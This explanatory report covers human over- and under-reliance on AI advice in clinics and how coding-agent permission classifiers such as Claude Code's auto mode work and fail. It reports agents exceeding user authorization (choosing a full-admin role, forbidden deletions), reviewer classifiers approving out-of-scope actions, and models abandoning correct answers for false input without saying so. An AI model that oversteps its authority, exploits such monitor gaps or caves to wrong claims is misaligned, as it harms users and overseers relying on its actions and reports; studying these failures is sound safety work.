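Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer fills in the patient's record, a program called AI Consult sends it to the language model GPT-4o, which checks it for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the three possible results. A green tick means the model found nothing wrong. A yellow bell means it has a comment, which the officer may open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before going on, but can then do as she likes. Penda wrote the thresholds between the colours into the model's prompt, so the model, not a deterministic rule, decides which colour appears.

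*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the program. The researchers gave it to 52 of 103 officers, chosen at random, and switched it off for the other 51. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what she learned from the model to patients she later saw without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and research staff phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. A treatment failure could be a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used the model.

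Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one clinic supplied 329 patients to the first group and 24 to the second), so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. A benefit of that size is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible, since the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

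In 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI Consult. However, the trial found no detectable change in whether officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the model's writing rather than better care.

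### What officers did after a red alert

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of all cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
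| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

The officers showed some ability to tell unsafe advice from sound advice, refusing the unsafe advice at almost twice the rate. But they still followed at least part of the unsafe advice in 25 of the 42 cases. Because sound advice was so much more common, their refusals included 206 detrimental overrides and only 17 corrective ones, if the panel was right about the advice.

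The panel found 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified, but in most of those the officer had followed part of the advice.

| Officer's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |

An alert might recommend measuring the blood pressure, dropping an antibiotic and booking a follow-up visit. An officer who does two of these has partly followed it, whether the item she left out was vital or pointless. The four outcomes introduced at the start of this report don't cover this case, because they are based on the assumption that people either accept or reject a recommendation as a whole.

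The panel's judgment of a response may also have depended heavily on its judgment of the advice. It approved 180 of the responses that followed the advice fully, and the same number followed advice it had rated as sound. But an officer may have known something the panel didn't, such as that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already tried the drug. Facts like these can justify overriding the advice, and a busy officer doesn't write all of them down.

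An "unjustified" response was also not necessarily harmful. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, at least a third of visits began with a red alert. If red alerts were about as common in the trial, the panel would have criticised the officer's response for far more than 2% of patients. Only about 2% had a treatment failure, so most of those responses would have had no bad result that a phone call two weeks later could detect.

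The 1,000 reviewed alerts also leave out every case in which the model missed a serious mistake and displayed a green tick. They therefore can't show how often officers trusted a wrong tick, which would be automation bias. They also can't show what would have happened if officers had followed all the sound advice, because nobody was assigned to follow it. Agweyu and colleagues tested the model as officers normally use it, with no rewards or penalties for following its advice.

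### The earlier study at the same clinics

A year earlier, the same program had looked more successful. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

The two studies' findings are more alike than their headlines suggest. Both found better results in the notes, and neither found a clear benefit for patients. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies also differed in design. During the earlier one, Penda actively encouraged its staff to use the program, and the effect on errors grew after it began doing so. Several authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI,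 which makes the model. OpenAI also gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the design or analysis of the later trial.

The earlier study found a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the visits and a 22% reduction when GPT-4.1 rated them. A company that asks one model to judge whether people were right to follow another may get an overly favorable answer, since the two models could share preferences.

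During that study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the program. They may have learned to give better care, or only to write notes that don't trigger alerts. Either way, the change doesn't show up in a count of followed and refused alerts, because a clinician who has already adjusted triggers no alert.

### A second examination of the same patient

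In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers who saw 660 patients in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A worker drafted a plan with tests, a diagnosis and prescriptions, received comments from a language model, and could then revise the plan. An on-site physician independently examined and treated each patient, and later compared the worker's plans from before and after the comments without being told which was which. Because the physician had examined the patient, the comparison did not depend only on what somebody chose to write down, as it does when reviewers read notes.

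The workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, while useless tests rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

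Laboratory results showed a similar pattern. After the model's comments, workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of them negative. In the remaining case, the model had advised confirming that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. This case would look like influence in a log that recorded only whether the plan changed after the advice, even though the worker did the opposite of what the model suggested.

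The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Judged against the physician's plan, 53% of the suggestions would have improved the worker's plan, 35% would have made it worse, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Dividing the study's counts gives the share of each kind of suggestion that workers followed.

| Type of suggestion | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed |
|---|---|---|
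| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Workers were good at rejecting bad advice about what to tell the patient, perhaps because that is a large part of their training. They did hardly better than chance on advice about laboratory tests. The exact percentages may be somewhat off, because GPT-5 sorted the suggestions and the on-site physicians could be wrong. The workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, and someone responsible for a prescription might be choosier.

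Part of the problem was that the model received only what the worker had written. The researchers later gave it the physician's description of the symptoms instead, which improved its suggestions about tests. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's.

Academic physicians in Kano then reviewed the notes of 59 patients, whom the researchers picked because the on-site physician expected serious harm from the original plan or rated the two plans very differently. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same patients, the on-site physicians saw a drop of 3.6 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement between the two groups seems to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment.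 The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have doubted that these patients would keep taking the pills. Abaluck and colleagues couldn't settle which group was right. Their result is a reason to be careful with the Kenyan figure of 71.6%, which also comes from physicians who judged cases afterwards.

### Advice that is wrong

Researchers who plant errors in a model's advice know in advance which recommendations are wrong, whereas in ordinary use they have to work that out afterwards. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations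 from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the original recommendations, while the other got a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The second column mixes sound and flawed cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the flawed cases, because the average of 90.5% and 62% is roughly 76%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

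Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that physicians who took it were still vulnerable. No group worked without the model either, so the 62% might be worse than these physicians would have managed by themselves, or about the same.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues made that comparison possible in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) by recording each physician's own answer first. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After the first answer, the physician saw the answer of a system built on Llama-4 Scout, along with passages the model had cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change her own. Nobody planted errors, so the model's wrong answers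 were real mistakes.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow a split by whether the model was right.

| | Decisions | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Model wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

The advice helped overall because the model was right seven times as often as it was wrong. When it was wrong, physicians were much less accurate than they had been alone. By the identities for final accuracy given earlier, corrective overrides made up 4.2% of all decisions and detrimental overrides 9.1%. Using the model's answers without review would have been 87.5% accurate. This doesn't justify skipping review in a clinic, because the study used written questions, mostly from public exam collections, and the researchers kept only those for which the system rated the relevant text it had found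 as sufficient.

The citations strongly affected what physicians did. The next table covers the cases where only the physician or only the model was right at first.

| | No passage seemed to support the model | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

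Apparent support was a useful signal on average. On the questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting passage and 66% of the time otherwise. But a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and physicians often didn't notice the difference. The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also relied on the physicians' ratings of the passages instead of varying the passages themselves, so physicians who already leaned towards the model's answer may have been more likely to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it.

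### Does a fluent explanation change what people do?

A language model can support a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation, while a scoring formula produces only a score. Many people suspect that such explanations make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it found had tested it directly. A direct test would give people the same advice in confident and in hesitant prose, and measure how often they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong.

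There is better evidence on explanations, which are distinct from fluency. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either with no model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Compared with no model, a bare diagnosis raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but both gains could be chance. A step-by-step explanation raised it by 12.2 points. The researchers conclude that the steps helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes.

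Some of that gain came from the model being right more often when it explained its steps. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases with explanations and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. A radiologist who copied every answer would therefore have scored 5 percentage points higher with the explanations, which is most of the 7.2-point difference between those two groups. The higher average accuracy doesn't establish that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

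Following advice more often can raise accuracy even if people do it indiscriminately. Suppose a model is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer follows 60% of its answers, chosen at random. She will be right 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. If explanations lead her to follow 80%, still at random, she will be right 65% of the time, but she will also accept 80% of the model's mistakes instead of 60%.

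In a November 2026 experiment on used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues, 240 participants saw a verdict that combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some also saw the two separate assessments, and some saw an explanation in words. Explanations improved accuracy because they made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also followed the verdict more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that the system was right 75% of the time with or without agreement. Seeing the assessments disagree didn't change participants' decisions.

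There are fewer other experiments outside medicine, and they are mostly smaller. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answers were wrong. It also notes that researchers have paid much less attention to people who reject correct advice, and that explanations didn't eliminate such rejections in one study where the model was considerably more accurate than the participants.

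A model that searches guidelines and shows its searches gives the reader more to check than one that only explains itself. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians compare outputs from versions of a model with and without tools on 315 cases. The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases. Some of this trust was deserved. For a young woman with poorly controlled asthma and a racing heart, the version without tools recommended the standard drug, adenosine. The version with tools looked up the guidelines, found that adenosine was dangerous for her and chose another drug. But the physicians also ranked some wrong answers first. They ranked outputs without treating patients, so the study measures what they said they would adopt.

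### Two mistakes that need different remedies

If people simply follow the model more often, they will override good advice less often but also follow bad advice more often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. By the panel's ratings, the Kenyan red alerts contained 22 sound pieces of advice for every unsafe one, so getting people to follow more of it would mostly have improved decisions. In Nigeria, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful suggestions was only about three to two, so getting people to follow more of them would have led to many bad changes along with the good ones.

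People often neglect good advice for practical reasons. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct feedback. Penda then made the program run automatically. It also considered having the model check the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field. It also made red alerts about gaps in the patient's history rarer, to avoid the alert fatigue seen with rule-based warnings. These changes make good advice easier to use, but they don't help anyone recognise when the advice is wrong.

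*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The trial shows how much good advice can go unused, and warning these physicians to be sceptical of the model would have addressed the wrong problem.

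To catch bad advice, people need a signal that varies from case to case and shows them when to look harder. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal on 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the score combines sound and flawed cases, it is unclear whether they rejected more errors, accepted more good advice, or both. The trial also did not test the benchmark figure and the lights separately.

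The planted errors were probably easier for the traffic light to detect than natural ones would be. A researcher who alters one model's recommendation creates a mistake that the three rating models have no special reason to share, but Ding found that natural mistakes are often common to several models. If the rating models share a mistake, the light could turn green and appear to confirm a wrong recommendation to the physician. In the dermatology study, physicians who saw apparent support for a wrong answer gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time.

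How people work with the text may matter as much as what the screen displays. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a model that the researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. People who relied on the model too much tended to start without reading the task and to paste whole paragraphs of its output. Some hesitated over a false statement and accepted it anyway. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully first. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to rely less on the model, so the study can't show that making everyone read first would help. The dermatologists had to answer first, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the model was wrong.

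## Can software do the overriding instead of a person?

A programming agent may propose dozens of shell commands in an hour, and asking its user about each one can cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In auto mode, a second model answers most of these prompts instead of the user. Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and is now the default for new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

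### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each proposed action goes through three steps in a fixed order, and the first step that applies determines the outcome.

1. Claude Code compares the action with permission rules that the user or the company has written. An allow rule commits it, a deny rule refuses it, and an ask rule escalates it to the user.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code commits anything that only reads files, along with edits to files inside the project folder. Programmers can review such edits later in their version-control software.
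3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a Claude model that allows or blocks the action. This includes most shell commands and anything that uses the network.

There are some exceptions. For example, changes to certain protected files go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, made without reasoning and with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Both stages use the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

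When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. Users can't change these limits. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated overnight session, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

### Which parts are deterministic

In Claude Code, ordinary code matches actions against the permission rules, checks whether a file is in the project folder, and counts blocked actions. It also denies an action if the classifier's reply is unreadable. Only the classifier's verdict can change from one run to the next, but it decides the cases that the fixed rules leave open.

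Anthropic lets companies write a "hard deny" list that no user request can override. The name can be misleading, because the entries are ordinary sentences that the classifier interprets, not fixed code. A permission rule that denies an action is different, because code checks it before the classifier runs.

Instructions in the chat are weaker still. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads to the shared code, but it has to find that message at every check. The message can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

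Most security instructions don't fit into such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined CLAUDE.md files, where programmers write standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code's built-in controls could express 16.6% of the security rules in these files, according to an automatic estimate, and human labels suggested that even this was too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. A company can therefore combine fixed rules with a classifier. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, deny the most dangerous commands by fixed rule and let the classifier judge the rest, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

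### The same dangerous commands, shown to people and to the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. Of these commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped by only the tester or only the classifier, and the rest of the table is calculated from the totals.

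| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Human reviewers added after the classifier would probably catch few of the remaining dangerous commands.

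The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Someone who saw only three prompts a day might therefore do better than these testers.

The setting limits what the experiment can show about programmers at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and a programmer who knows a project well might notice a strange command sooner. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic, which makes the product, ran the comparison and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

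Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

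For many users the alternative to the classifier was no review at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Users who did get prompts rejected 3% of them, but they rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. Attention probably explains part of the gap, because a plan arrives once, while the user is thinking about the task. But most single commands are also harmless and deserve approval. The button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", so the 39% includes people who saw no danger in the first plan and only wanted a better one. A shop that recalls a faulty model of headphones could still use the idea by having a manager approve one rule for the 200 refunds instead of approving each one.

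The cost of a review matters as much as its accuracy. By the earlier formula, a review pays for itself only if the chance of a mistake is above r/(d · e), where r is the cost of a review, d is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, and e is the cost of a mistake. At the shop, a clerk's review costs four dollars and a mistake costs 100 dollars, so a clerk who catches as few mistakes as the testers did (d = 0.136) should check only proposals with at least a 29% chance of being wrong. A model that catches 89% of mistakes and costs one cent per review pays for itself if one proposal in 8,900 is wrong, as long as its false blocks cost almost nothing.

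### Error rates on real work and on vague requests

Anthropic tested the launch version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorized, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

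The two stages trade one of these errors for the other. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

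If overreach is rare, most blocks can be false even at a false-block rate of 0.4%. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier then correctly blocks 83 and wrongly blocks about 400, so its gate precision is 17%. If one in 100 overreaches, precision is 68%. Low precision does less harm here than in the refund shop, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false block. At a 0.4% rate, it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to reach 20 false blocks by chance, but false blocks can cluster when the classifier lacks a fact about the company, such as which servers belong to it.

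The classifier did far worse on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, in which permitted and forbidden targets looked much alike. Of the unsafe actions it attempted, 81.0% went ahead. Some never reached the classifier, but the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

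In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks to find out why reviewers fail, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The model reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 93%, and the one in Qwen Code approved 80%. The Codex and Qwen Code reviewers blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, though that difference could be chance.

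The main cause was missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The request didn't mention that the benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A careful human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess or ask.

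The researchers then added one sentence to each request, naming the permitted owner, environment and part of the software, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the added sentence | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
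| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stronger reviewing model was no substitute for the sentence. It didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the second stage all 197 times and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. This malfunction also raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions, so a manager who looked only at misses would wrongly see an improvement.

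When the agents had the sentence from the start, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. But the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave things out.

Software can also enforce a limit this precise without a model. The researchers' sentences gave the right label for all 389 combinations of request and target that they checked when applied to the original requests. A fixed gate that looked up each target's owner, environment and component in the company's records could therefore have avoided the misses that the model reviewers still made. The gate would need to look these up because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. When several models took the same test, reviewers with the added sentence but no tool results still missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4%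 for reviewers that also had the results.

### Do models override bad advice themselves?

An agent also has to judge what its tools return, since a search result can be false and a program can have a bug. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic, then falsified the tools' output. They also tested each model without tools to find out which questions it could answer by itself.

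The researchers call the last column below the override rate. It counts cases where the tool's false result replaced an answer the model could get right unaided, so a high figure means the model often failed to override the tool.

| Tool | False result | Model repeated it | Repeated it where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
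| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Summary | A main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Summary | A false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Arithmetic | Off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Arithmetic | Off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after a falsified search. Results varied widely between models. On arithmetic with the smaller errors, Muse Glimmer gave up 4.7% of the answers it could get right, and GPT-5.4-nano gave up 60.2%. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were given a smaller search test and gave up between 33% and 40% of such answers.

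Models often detected a problem with a false tool result but repeated it anyway. Two Qwen models that show their full reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they gave the false number. In most of those runs, they had also written down the correct number. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning to the user. Instructing six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the share of false numbers repeated from 40.2% to 30.4%, without making the models less accurate when the tool was right. Ordinary code could have caught some of the cruder errors. For example, a simple format check would reject a falsified search result that gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

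Models' answers also shift toward what people tell them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models in 21 settings on 61 published medical cases. After reading a mistaken clinician's diagnoses and plans, the models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. An expert's input raised that rate by 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the right diagnosis from the expert's list.

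The researchers then challenged each model's diagnosis, arguing for the right one if the model was wrong and for a plausible alternative if it was right.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

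GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to accept a correct argument as a wrong one, but it rejected nearly three-quarters of the valid corrections. A hospital that wants a model to catch its doctors' mistakes needs one that often accepts correct arguments and rarely accepts wrong ones, and none of these models did both.

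Small changes in how a clinician presents an opinion can help. In three models, adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the loss from mistaken input while preserving the benefit of expert input.

The source of the bad advice also matters, though not always in the same direction. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a pilot in which Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding. Claude Opus 5 gave up a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding came from an image-analysis tool, but in ten of the same 13 when it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The two versions also differed in format, and the models had to request the tool's finding but not the radiologist's, so the attribution to a radiologist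 may not explain the difference.

In arithmetic, the effect was reversed. Six of the models that Yang, Song and colleagues tested repeated 40.2% of the false numbers from the tool, but only 1.8% of those from the user. The prompt in the tool version told the models to use the tool, which may have discouraged them from doubting it. A company therefore can't assume that a model that rejects false information from a tool will also reject it from a colleague.

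These results support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse at recognising overreach.

### Where a fixed rule does better, and where a model does

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and no argument can change it. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Because the classifier's verdicts can change from one run to the next, the company has to store each one, like any other model output.

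A model can judge whether an action fits what the user asked for, which a fixed rule can't do. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent picked a role with full administrative control. A classifier model detected the mismatch. A rule against that role would also have blocked an administrator who needed it.

The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do, which limits any rule or model that judges by the text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one folder and the entire source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files changed and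 which connections the command attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

On one benchmark, harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of Caper's tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. On another, where the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The method works for files because the system can restore them, but a shop can't try out a bank transfer and then undo it.

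A model reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes. In the version of Qwen Code that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested, the same model proposed the actions and reviewed them. Qwen Code's high miss rate doesn't prove that this is harmful, because the missing limits explain most of the errors and Codex did worse with two different models. But Ding found that even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. A fixed rule's errors come from whoever wrote it, not from the agent, and the rule repeats them every time, as with the airline's baggage gate and its 40 wrong refusals.

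Rules and models also differ in how far their explanations can be trusted. If a rule refuses a refund because the total is over 100 dollars, that is the actual cause of the refusal, but the reason a model gives for its decision may not be the actual cause. In the pilot with medical images, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that a patient's diaphragm had its normal dome shape. After reading the false finding, it wrote that the image showed the dome was gone. Models that gave up a correct answer almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with their earlier one.

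A reviewer's notes can still help an engineer find a fault. Codex rates how well the user's request covers an action and how risky the action is. With the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of those anyway. In 15 of the 16, its notes described the action as reversible or small in scale. A low risk had offset the lack of permission, just as an old account could offset a large refund in the shop's risk score. One line of ordinary code could block everything with a low authorization rating, but it would also block any permitted actions with that rating.

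### The Simplex architecture

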